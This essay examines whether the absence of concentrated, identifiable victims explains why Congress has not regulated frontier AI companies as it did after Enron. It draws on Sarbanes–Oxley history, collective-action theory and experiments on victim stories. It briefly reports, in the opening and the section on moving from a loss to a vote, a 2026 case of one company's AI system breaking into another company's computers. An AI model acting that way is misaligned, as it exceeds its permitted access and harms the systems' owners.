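# Whether AI governance crises lack the concentrated victims that drove past corporate reforms

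## The claim and the terms it uses

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is the main United States law on how listed companies audit their accounts and how their executives and directors answer for them. Congress passed it after a run of accounting scandals, the best known at the energy company Enron, in which employees lost retirement savings and shareholders lost billions of dollars. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have since had crises too. One board fired its chief executive and took him back within five days. In 2026 one company's AI system broke into another company's computers. These episodes did not wipe out large numbers of people's retirement savings, and by September 2026 Congress had passed no law on how such companies must govern themselves. Some people think this is because lawmakers act when voters have lost something, and too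 few voters have yet lost enough because of AI companies. Different people have made different parts of this argument, and some parts could be true even if others are false.

### Enron, the Act and OpenAI

Enron began as a natural gas pipeline company and became a trader of energy contracts during the 1990s. By 2001 it was the seventh largest listed company in the United States, with revenue above $100 billion and more than 20,000 employees. Trading required large lines of credit, and to borrow cheaply Enron needed a good credit rating, which depended on accounts that showed steady earnings and modest debt. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) describes how Enron moved assets into affiliated entities that it left out of its published accounts. By October 2000 these entities held about $27 billion of its $60 billion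 in assets. The chief financial officer ran some of these partnerships, with the board's approval, and profited from their deals with Enron. In October 2001 the press exposed the dealings and Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Investors sold their shares, a merger with the rival firm Dynegy fell through, rating agencies downgraded Enron's debt, and on 2 December the company filed for bankruptcy. Corrected accounts eliminated over 80% of the profits it had reported since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Enron Collapse* (2004). Thousands of employees who held Enron shares in their retirement accounts lost their jobs and much of their savings.

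The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate the auditors of listed companies, and it barred auditors from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audit. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' financial reports, and those who wilfully certify false ones face up to 20 years in prison. Only independent directors may sit on the board committee that hires and oversees the auditor. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep error and fraud out of the accounts, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also report on them. Congress also authorised $776 million for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, for 2003, compared with the $469 million the administration had requested. The law remains in force, though people still dispute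 it. Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports on a June 2025 hearing about section 404's auditor requirement. That same month Senate Republicans dropped a plan to abolish the oversight board after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that a budget bill could not include it, according to Radical Compliance's *DC Dithers Over PCAOB, State AI Laws* (2025).

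A governance crisis is a breakdown in how a company is controlled or overseen, such as a board conflict, a broken commitment or concealed conduct. The usual AI example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all humanity. The board's independent directors held no shares. On 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered him a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back by 22 November. One of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

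OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair and published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. According to the passage 9to5Mac (2024) quoted, it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The Enron scandal, by contrast, centred on false statements to investors. Most of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act would not have applied to OpenAI anyway, because the company had no listed shares.

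### Three claims

The argument that AI crises lack the victims who drove earlier reform contains three claims:

- A: Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act because the scandals had identifiable losers, and would not have passed it without them.
- B: Crises at AI companies have no such losers, because the harms are speculative or diffuse.
- C: Lawmakers will therefore not act on these crises before a material disaster.

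Speculative harm is harm that may happen but has not. Diffuse harm has happened, or is happening, but is spread so widely that each person's share is small or hard to notice. A material disaster is an event that causes deaths, injuries or large financial losses.

Part of claim A appears in a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which attacks the Act as hasty and harmful. According to the commentary, the devious accounting at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom troubled the public less than the sudden failure of big businesses, "injuring many workers and pensioners". It does not claim that Congress would have done nothing if those workers had not been hurt. Its main complaint is that the remedies had no connection to why the companies failed. If that is right, the victims may explain why Congress acted but not much of what it enacted.

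Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) made a claim close to B in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, written a week after Altman's return. They judged that the chaos had so far mattered most to the company, its staff and investors, and people who work on AI. They concluded that companies under commercial pressure cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, so any rules society wants will have to come from government. This is a view about what ought to happen, and they did not go on to make claim C, which is a forecast.

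Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, gave the loosest version of the forecast when he said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Such a moment might frighten people without harming anyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has described a much more severe event. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes him on a conversation with the head of an AI company, whom Russell did not name. The executive expected no government action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and considered that the best case, since the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that he held much the same view himself. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in an interview transcribed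 in Grabien's *Fmr. OpenAI Member Helen Toner on AI Regulation from Congress* that many people in AI safety share this fear. She hoped that incidents in which nobody got hurt might be enough to prompt action.

Others argue against waiting. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argued that once an industry warns that its own products could cause catastrophe, there should be no more debate over whether government must act. She cited the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the end of the Cold War as occasions when Washington used a commission to rethink its role. Of the two, only the attacks had victims. But a commission falls well short of a law, and Baird was saying what Congress should do. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was also talking about what should be done. Roll Call (2024) quoted him as saying that regulation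 will almost certainly come too late if it waits for concrete harms. His point is a reason to care whether claim C is true, rather than evidence against it.

Each claim can be true or false without the others. Suppose A is true, and Congress needed the pensioners in 2002. It might still act on AI without similar victims, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have asked for more oversight, and C would then be false. Or suppose A is false, and Congress would have passed the Act simply to calm a falling stock market. It could still leave AI alone until a disaster because of party conflict or deference to the president, and C would then be true for reasons unrelated to victims. Claim B is a factual claim about who has lost what. If people have lost heavily from failures at AI companies and lawmakers have done nothing for them, B is false but C can still be true. If a legislature regulates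 frontier AI developers before anyone has lost anything, B is true and C is false.

A and B together don't prove C either. Claim A is about a single law that Congress passed in the summer of 2002. Getting from there to C requires assuming that every legislature always needs what Congress needed then. C also implicitly raises the threshold from identifiable losers to a material disaster. If an AI company cheated two hundred customers out of a week's pay each, they would all be identifiable losers, but few people would call it a disaster.

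### Concentrated, identifiable, realised

In this debate, the word "victims" combines three properties. Victims are concentrated if they are a limited group of people who each suffer a large loss and know who caused it. A victim is identifiable if they are a particular named person known to have been harmed, rather than a statistic. A harm is realised if it has already happened.

Enron shows that a loss can have one of these properties without the others. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, more than half of American families then had money in the stock market, directly or indirectly. A family whose mutual fund held a few Enron shares suffered a realised loss, but it was so small that the family may never have noticed it and no reporter would have written about it. An Enron employee with a retirement account full of company stock suffered a loss with all three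 properties. Total investor losses include both, and it is easy to quote the total while picturing the employee.

The distinction also affects which precedents are relevant. ABC News contrasted the inaction on AI with the fast response of Congress and the White House to the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases, the harm was already under way and did not fall on a limited group. These cases fit Warner's remark reasonably well, but they are poor evidence that losses have to be concentrated to prompt action.

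A near miss shows a danger but causes little or no lasting harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that definitions of an "AI incident" differ on whether near misses qualify and whether actual harm is required. In the AI debate, a warning shot is a near miss or disaster that makes a larger future danger vivid to the public and to lawmakers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term for a limited disaster and argues that one probably wouldn't slow the companies down. In its mathematical model of the race to build human-level AI, a developer suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows. A higher estimate of that harm therefore doesn't change how leading compares with following, so the pressure to go first stays the same. A warning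 shot could change developers' behaviour if it were bad enough to make regulators impose liability. If the model is right, a frightening accident does little good unless a law follows, but the model doesn't cover how legislators behave.

### From a loss to a vote

Several things must happen before people who suffer a loss can bring about a law. They must know about the loss and where it came from. The public must pay attention, there must be someone to blame, and a bill must be ready. The bill's opponents must be too weak to stop it, and it must come to a vote.

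People who each lost a little may not organise. The economist Mancur Olson called them a latent group, a large group with a shared interest whose members each have too little at stake to act together. Attention is easier to get after what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time and that moves an issue up the agenda. Enron's fall from admired company to bankruptcy in under three months was one. Senate investigators could also blame the board, which had approved the finance chief's partnerships, and the auditor, which had advocated some of the faulty accounting. Blame was harder to place at OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

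The bill usually comes from a policy entrepreneur, a person who keeps a proposal ready and takes on the work of promoting it when an opportunity comes. The Progressive (2026) published a call for "prepared legislation on the shelf" for the day an AI catastrophe makes new rules politically possible. Fortune (2026) listed two bills already in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. So a lack of bills does not explain the delay, and opposition explains more of it. In September 2026, President Trump was leading the resistance to new oversight and called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", while the Speaker of the House largely deferred to him.

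Only the loss and the people who know they lost require victims by definition. Attention can come from a near miss, or from chief executives who say publicly that their products may be dangerous. An investigation can find someone to blame before anyone is hurt. Hawley, for example, opened one into OpenAI that same September, after its system hacked another AI company. If substitutes like these can get a bill to a vote, claim C is false, even if it took the losses of many pensioners to do so in 2002.

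## Why concentrated losses move lawmakers more than spread ones

People usually give one of two reasons why a few large losses should do more than many small ones to produce a law. The lobbying argument, from the economist Mancur Olson, is that people who have lost a great deal will organise and demand change, while people who have lost a little won't bother. The sympathy argument is that one named person in trouble moves an audience more than a statistic about thousands. It relies mostly on charitable-giving experiments, which have held up poorly.

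### When lobbying is worth the trouble

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about why people who all want the same thing often do nothing to get it. Take a bill that would benefit every member of a group, including members who did nothing to help pass it. A member who thinks only of personal gain will work for the bill if

*p* × *s* > *c*

where *s* is the person's stake, meaning what the law would be worth to them, *p* is the amount by which their own effort raises the chance that the law passes, and *c* is what the effort costs them in time and money. This simplifies Olson's own algebra but keeps the main point.

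In a bigger group, one person's letter is a smaller part of the campaign, so *p* falls. If the members share a fixed total gain, *s* falls too. Writing to a senator still takes about the same effort. Each member can also see that the law's passage depends on whether enough other people lobby, and that one more letter won't change the outcome. The group may therefore do no lobbying, even if every member wants the law.

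The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of actual losses at Enron or elsewhere. Suppose 20,000 employees of a failed company lose a total of $1.3 billion, and 80 million shareholders lose a total of $180 billion. Suppose also that 330 million people face a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $1 million. Each person's expected loss, the loss multiplied by its probability, is $1,000. Assume for now that a law would be worth as much to each person as they have lost or expect to lose, and that a modest lobbying effort costs $50.

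| Group | Total loss | Loss per person | Increase in the law's chance that would justify $50 of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 employees | $1.3 billion | $65,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 80 million shareholders | $180 billion | $2,250 | 1 in 45 |
| 330 million people facing a possible catastrophe | $330 billion (expected) | $1,000 (expected) | 1 in 20 |

The shareholders have lost nearly 140 times as much in total as the employees, but each shareholder has much less reason to act. No one who sends one of 80 million letters can believe that it raises a bill's chances by 1 in 45.

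But a 1 in 1,300 chance of changing the outcome is also a lot to expect from a letter. If each employee had a 1 in 20,000 share of the influence, $50 of effort would return $3.25, so employees acting only from self-interest would not write either. Their advantage is that someone can organise them cheaply. They know one another and may have a union with a membership list, and a union that asked each of them for $100 would raise $2 million. Olson thought large organisations survived by offering members something that non-members could not get, such as insurance or help with a grievance, and lobbied as a by-product.

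Companies rarely have this problem. Suppose a bill would cost five companies $100 million each. If one of them can raise the chance of defeating it by five percentage points, that company gains an expected $5 million, so a $1 million campaign is worthwhile even if the other four do nothing. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2018) took Olson's central idea to be that small, cohesive groups will predictably beat large latent ones, and he thought the history of financial regulation supported it.

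The assumption that a law is worth what a person has lost is doubtful, because a rule about which consulting services an auditor may sell gives a ruined employee none of the $65,000 back. Someone who cared only about money would lobby for compensation, or sue, and leave audit rules to others. Victims who campaign for reform are often angry or want to spare other people the same loss, and the inequality leaves out both motives. It also predicts less political activity than there is, since millions of people vote and sign petitions with almost no chance of changing the result. A loss that has already happened probably makes people angrier than the risk of one, but that is a psychological claim that isn't part of Olson's theory.

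The catastrophe differs from the shareholders' losses mostly in what people can know, since an expected loss of $1,000 is not so far below $2,250. Shareholders can see their losses on a brokerage statement, but nobody facing the catastrophe can know that they will be a loser. The same holds for a smaller disaster. If an accident were certain to kill 10,000 Americans next year, chosen at random, each person would face a risk of about 1 in 33,000. The 10,000 could not find each other to form an association, though their families could afterwards. So even a harm that will fall very heavily on a few people looks diffuse beforehand, because everyone holds a small share of the risk. This is the best theoretical reason to expect lawmakers to wait for a disaster.

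### Laws that impose costs on a few for the benefit of many

The United States has many laws that burden a few companies for everyone's benefit, though such laws would almost never pass if Olson's argument were complete. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson explained this by distinguishing four kinds of politics, based on whether a policy's costs fall on a few people or many and whether its benefits go to a few or many.

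| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised industry resists while the public barely notices, as with pollution controls |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: a small group wins a favour that nobody else has much reason to oppose, such as a subsidy | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most people gain, as with state pensions |

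A rule requiring frontier AI developers to test their models before release is a case of entrepreneurial politics. A few companies would pay for the tests, and everyone would benefit from a lower chance of a serious accident. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act has the same structure. Auditors and listed companies bore most of the cost, and shareholders stood to gain from more honest accounts. A fund to repay Enron's employees out of general taxation would have been client politics. Although the public remembers those employees, Congress passed a law mainly for shareholders, who are a diffuse group.

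Wilson argued that such laws pass because somebody takes up the cause of people who have not organised. This policy entrepreneur exposes a scandal or uses a crisis to put the industry on the defensive, and ties the bill to something nearly everyone values, such as health or safety. The entrepreneur also has a private reason to do this, since a bill worth $2,250 to each voter may make the career of the senator who sponsors it. For that senator, *p* × *s* can exceed *c* even if it doesn't for an individual voter. The industry can still outspend everyone else, but during a scandal few legislators want voters to see them taking its side.

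In Wilson's account, reform requires a scandal or a crisis and someone with the skill to use it. Victims with large individual losses would help but aren't necessary. A company caught hiding a dangerous product could provide the scandal before the product had hurt anyone. On this theory, claim C is too strong in saying that lawmakers will not act on AI before a material disaster.

Some AI laws would belong elsewhere in Wilson's table. A law making developers pay authors for training data would set two organised groups against each other. A licensing rule that large developers could afford and small ones could not would partly be a favour to the large ones. That is one possible reading of the calls for oversight from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and a more generous one is that they really are worried. Either way, when part of the industry asks for rules, the opposition is weaker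 than one would expect from the table.

### Investors as a latent group

Coffee argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that investors, though they include pension funds and very rich people, are a classic latent group, dispersed and badly organised compared with the financial firms that oppose them. The firms usually dominate, but a major crisis changes this for a while by encouraging "political entrepreneurs" to take on the work of organising investors. Roberta Romano's much more hostile account of how the Sarbanes–Oxley Act passed also gives policy entrepreneurs a large part.

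If Coffee is right, the claim that concentrated victims drove the Act needs revising. Small shareholders in Enron and WorldCom far outnumbered the ruined employees, who account for less than 1% of the money lost in the illustrative figures above. Most of the people who lost money in 2002 were therefore part of a diffuse group. But unlike the potential victims of an AI catastrophe, they had already suffered their losses and could see them. Claim A, that the Act needed identifiable losers, could still be true if the employees mattered as the public face of a much larger group. In that case, their influence came from how their stories affected other people, because they had too little lobbying power to explain the Act's passage.

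Coffee also explained why such reforms tend to erode. Once public anger has passed, the organised side resumes its opposition, and enforcement weakens before the legislature starts repealing provisions. He called this the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traced it to 1720, when the shares of Britain's South Sea Company collapsed and Parliament banned joint-stock companies without a royal charter. The American securities laws that followed the 1929 crash lasted largely untouched until the 1980s, but the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the banking crisis, stayed intact for a few years at most.

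Coffee attributed the difference between 1929 and 2008 partly to villains. The 1929 crash produced vivid ones, whose conduct matched the reforms that were needed. After 2008, he wrote, the public had "no more than a dim idea of who the villain was". He added that nobody could seriously have proposed repealing the rules on mutual funds after Bernard Madoff's fraud, whereas banks could quietly argue about the size at which a bank should face stricter supervision. But Madoff had thousands of ruined clients as well as a memorable name, so one can't use the case to separate the effect of a villain from the effect of victims.

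Coffee's discussion of systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, is the part of his argument most relevant to AI. He called preventing this risk a "political orphan". Pension funds and unions normally speak for investors, but here they may side with the banks, because safer lending can mean less lending and fewer jobs. People also don't know in advance whether the next banking crisis will harm them. Catastrophic risk from AI raises both problems. Someone whose pension fund owns technology shares, or whose employer relies on AI, could be a victim but also benefits from faster development.

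Coffee draws his pattern mainly from crashes that led to laws, so his evidence can't show how often crashes lead to no new law. He also found that the European Union reformed more slowly than the United States after 2008 but undid much less of its reforms, which he attributed to no single party being able to take control in Brussels and reverse course. A theory based on how Congress reacts to scandal may therefore be a poor guide to other legislatures.

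### One victim or many

In 1987 a child known as "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas, and the public donated more than $700,000. Stories like this are the usual illustration of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to statistical victims with the same need. They are weak evidence on their own, because nobody keeps track of the appeals for named children that raised nothing.

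Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the effect in four experiments on and around a university campus in Pennsylvania. Participants filled in an unrelated survey and received five one-dollar bills and a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave facts about hunger in Africa, including that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. The other had a photograph and a short description of one girl.

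Half of the 121 participants in the first experiment began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to numbers. Among participants who didn't read the lesson, those who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. The gap nearly vanished among those who read the lesson, because they gave the girl only $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. Overall, the type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations, after setting aside what the lesson explained.

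In a later experiment with 159 people, the researchers added a letter that described the girl and also gave the statistics. People gave $2.38 on average after reading about the girl alone, $1.14 after reading the statistics alone, and $1.43 after reading both. In another experiment, 165 people either solved arithmetic problems or described their feelings before reading the letter. Doing arithmetic reduced gifts to the girl but didn't change gifts to the statistical victims. In the remaining experiment, all 99 people received a version of the lesson, and the type of victim then had no significant effect on gifts. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for the individual without creating any for the group.

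That would weaken the case for relying on a tearful witness to get a bill through a committee, since committees hear the totals too. But it is doubtful that the basic effect is real. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) pointed out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that the two letters differed in more than the number of victims. The girl's letter had a picture, told a story, and explained how a gift would help her. The other letter had no picture, listed facts, and described whole populations, including adults. Any of these differences could have raised the donations.

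Lee and Feeley pooled 41 studies of the identifiable victim effect in 2016 and found an average correlation of .05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That correlation explains a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was most reliable when a request for money showed a photograph of a single child who was suffering from poverty and bore little blame for it. An adult with an empty retirement account fits only part of that description. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same studies, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average fell to .002.

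Maier and colleagues also repeated the Pennsylvania experiment on a large scale. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists their 2024 attempt as a failure. The type of victim accounted for 0.0% of the variation, with a margin of error reaching only 0.3%. In the original experiment, it accounted for 6%.

Some evidence points the other way. *Helping one or helping many*, a separate meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that people help less as the number of victims grows. But the number of victims is a slightly different question from whether they are identifiable, because a group of eight children can have names and faces too. And in most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim changed what people felt but not how much they were willing to give. Perhaps named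 victims do stir emotion, but the emotion rarely leads people to give more.

### From donations to laws

Even a solid effect on donations would not transfer easily to legislation. A donor gives a dollar or two of their own money, in private, with nobody arguing against it, while a legislator makes a decision that binds other people, after months of pressure from a party, constituents and lobbyists. A donation also goes, or seems to go, to the girl in the picture, whereas a safety law protects strangers who have not yet been harmed and does nothing for the person whose story inspired it. Hart and colleagues cite earlier research in which an identified victim drew more help when the money was for that victim than when it was for the victim's group, and most regulation is for the group.

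Hart and colleagues asked about policy, which is rare in this field. In their first experiment, 924 Americans read an appeal about one poor single mother, five of them, millions of them, or one alongside the millions, and then rated three possible bills in Congress. In their second, 1,085 people read about one hungry girl or about girls across Kenya, in otherwise matching words, and rated two kinds of government spending. In both experiments, the number of victims made no significant difference to policy support, emotions or intended donations, though the samples were too small to detect an effect as slight as .05. Participants in the first experiment were far more willing to support bills for mothers in the United States than for mothers in Kenya. Support may depend more on whether voters see the victims as people like themselves than on how many victims there are.

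Earlier work on policy had even found the reverse of the identifiable victim effect. As Hart and colleagues recount, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people either a story about one poor person or statistics about poverty in the United States. Those who saw the statistics supported welfare more, probably because a story about one person leads the audience to ask what that person did wrong. Enron's employees faced a similar question, since many had chosen to keep company shares in their retirement accounts.

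Two older findings that Small and colleagues describe fit the AI case better than their own experiments do. In one, the housing charity Habitat for Humanity asked for money to build a house for a family. Some people read that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". Neither group learned which family it was, so names and photographs played no part, but people gave more when the family had already been selected. This difference resembles the one between a realised harm and a future one. In the other finding, people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones and punished them more. If that holds in politics, a reformer may get further with a culprit than with a victim, which would agree with Coffee's remarks about vivid villains. Both results deserve some caution because they date from the same period as the experiments that later failed to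 replicate.

### Stories sent to legislators

A better test is to measure what legislators themselves respond to. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher with stories and 28% higher with expert information. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

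Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe emails about AI sent to legislators in late 2021. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. Another, about growing competition between the United States and China, had no victim. Legislators were just as interested in emails about competition as in emails about ethics, and stories worked about as well as fact sheets. A story therefore didn't seem to need a victim to interest them. But the emails went out a year before the release of ChatGPT, when most legislators knew little about AI, and clicks on an email are weak evidence of how legislators would vote.

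Other trials suggest that it matters who tells the story. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, reports on five randomised trials at Penn State, each of 5,946 to 11,212 emails to state and federal policymakers who had worked on substance use. When senders described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it, more recipients opened the attached fact sheet. When senders told somebody else's story, engagement did not improve and sometimes fell. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suspected that policymakers found these stories inauthentic.

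A small experiment in Canada also offers no support for the idea that victims' stories persuade officials. Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, invited 263 policymakers and advisers in the Northwest Territories to an online briefing. Half the invitations included stories about two women whom government policies had affected. Four of the 133 people who received the stories attended, compared with 10 of the 130 who did not receive them. The researchers had predicted that the stories would raise attendance, but so few people attended that the gap could easily be chance.

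The Penn State result suggests that concentrated victims have a more specific advantage than general sympathy, because they can speak for themselves. A think tank that warns about a future AI catastrophe can describe an imaginary victim, or borrow a real one from another kind of harm, but it can't produce someone who has lived through the event. It could instead find an engineer who has left an AI company and says that what they saw there frightened them. Since emails about the sender's own motives also did well, such people might partly substitute for victims, though these trials didn't test that.

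### Whether the public will worry about a harm that has not happened

Legislators also care about what voters fear, and there is direct evidence about voters' fears of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group read nothing, while each of the other groups read five news headlines with short introductions about AI destroying or escaping the control of humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

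Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this result was borderline significant and did not replicate in the third study.

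The ratings may matter more to the argument about victims than these changes do. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and that present harms were more likely, but they rated the two about equally for impact if they happened. People seem to accept that a catastrophe would be terrible but doubt that it will happen. An actual accident might change their minds about the likelihood in a way that five headlines can't. However, the experiments measured opinions right after reading, and the main results are about beliefs, so people whose answers moved a quarter of a point on a survey scale may still not think about AI when voting.

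Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argued that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. Their reasons included that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect such messages to their own lives. They reported more concern when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. Those harms are more personal, but many of them are diffuse. For example, a worker who can't find a first job may never know whether AI was the cause. If these messages do work better, personal relevance may be enough to worry people without a large loss or a clear culprit, though by Olson's reasoning worry alone would not lead them to organise.

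Public opinion and the legislative agenda can also diverge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open how that fear affects funding and regulators' attention. Those depend on what officials choose to notice, which in the early years of AI policy was mostly economics and foreign rivals. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a study of how the federal AI agenda took shape, Schiff found that policymakers paid very little attention to events that showed social or ethical harm, including some with named victims. Official documents often mentioned ethics in general terms but seldom contained specific proposals to address it.

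## What Enron's victims did and did not win in 2002

Enron's retirees first testified to Congress 16 days after the company filed for bankruptcy, and again five weeks before Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. They had lost most of their savings and knew whom to blame. If concentrated victims drive reform, these retirees should have influenced when Congress acted and what the law gave them.

### The retirees' testimony

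The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on Enron's collapse on 18 December 2001. Kenneth Lay, Enron's chief executive, declined to come. The first witness was Janice Farmer, who had worked in the natural gas industry for 16 years and had retired a year earlier with nearly $700,000, all in Enron stock. According to the committee's official record, *An Overview of the Enron Collapse* (2005), she called to sell when the shares fell and learned that the retirement plan had frozen trading. She said she ended up with a cheque for $4,000. Her only pension, from another company, paid $63 a month.

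Charles Prestwood, a 63-year-old who had spent most of his career working on pipelines, had lost $1.3 million. He told the senators he had kept his shares out of loyalty and because analysts expected them to keep rising: "who wants to get off a winning horse?" Mary Bain Pearson, a 70-year-old Latin teacher, was an ordinary shareholder. She had bought Enron stock to pay for her care if she fell ill, and some for her ten-year-old granddaughter. She had lost much less than Prestwood, but she had been relying on the money, so her loss was more like an employee's than a typical shareholder's.

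The witnesses asked for reform as well as their money. Farmer said it might be too late to help her but that Congress could still stop the same thing from happening to others. Prestwood hoped for laws that would put every corporation "on the same page on keeping books", which is close to what the Act later tried to do.

Three more committees heard from workers in early February 2002. At the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee on 5 February, the leader of an electrical workers' union local in Portland, Oregon, spoke for staff at Portland General Electric, a utility Enron owned. Miller (2002), in *Retirement Insecurity*, listed eight employees or couples by name and the amount each had lost. Tim Ramsey, a 57-year-old lineman who had planned to retire the following year, had lost more than $985,000. Two days later, other employees appeared before the Senate's health, education, labour and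 pensions committee and the House education committee.

Farmer and Prestwood returned on 19 June for the Senate Judiciary Committee's "Victim Impact Panel". By then, Farmer (2002) was living on about $500 a month after paying for health insurance and medicine. She sat in the dark at night to save electricity and had gone through the winter without heating. She gave her last payment from the plan as $20,418, whereas in December she had mentioned $4,000. Either figure is less than 3% of what she once had. Prestwood (2002) said he was down to about $8,000 and had to sell five acres of family land to pay for necessities. Farmer asked the committee for help in getting the money back, and for punishment that was "more appropriately severe and swift".

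### How the accounts lost so much

A 401(k) is a retirement account into which employees pay part of their wages, often with a matching contribution from the employer. The account is uninsured, and the employee usually chooses the investments and bears any losses. In a traditional pension, the employer instead promises a fixed income, and a federal insurer pays most of it if the company fails.

Walker (2002), testifying as head of Congress's audit office, described Enron's retirement plan in *Private Pensions*. Employees could contribute up to 15% of their base pay. Enron added 50 cents for each dollar, up to a limit, in its own stock, which employees could not sell for other investments until they turned 50. At the end of 2000, 63% of the plan's assets were in Enron stock. If the company failed, employees with most of their savings in its stock could lose both their jobs and their pensions.

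Only 11% of the Enron stock in the plan came from matching contributions, according to Lawrence (2003), in *Pension Reform in the Aftermath of Enron*, though many people blamed the match. Employees had bought most of the rest with their own contributions, although they could choose from about twenty investments. They had some reason to, because the shares had risen for years and executives kept recommending them. On 26 September 2001 Lay told employees that $27 a share was "an incredible bargain". Three weeks later Enron announced a charge of about $1 billion against its earnings. The Portland workers had less choice at the start, because Enron had converted their shares in the utility into Enron shares when it bought the utility in 1997, but many then bought more. Steve Lacey, an emergency dispatcher in Portland, told Salon (*Enron's human toll*, 2002) that it was "very common" for colleagues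 to put everything into Enron.

In autumn 2001 Enron changed the firm that ran the plan, and participants could not move their money during the changeover. Lawrence, relying on the new firm's testimony, dates this freeze from the close of business on 26 October to 13 November. The share price fell 35% in that time, from $15.40 to $9.98. Prestwood remembered the freeze starting on 17 October, and Miller said the company had told his union to expect it from about 19 October.

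The freeze caused only a small part of the damage, whichever start date is used. An Enron share cost $81.38 in late January 2001 and had lost 81% of that value by 26 October. The fall during the freeze took away about another 7% of the January price, or about 20% if the freeze really began on 19 October, when the price was $26.05. According to Salon, Prestwood had owned 13,500 shares. At these prices they were worth about $208,000 on 26 October and $135,000 when the freeze ended. He still held all of them in December.

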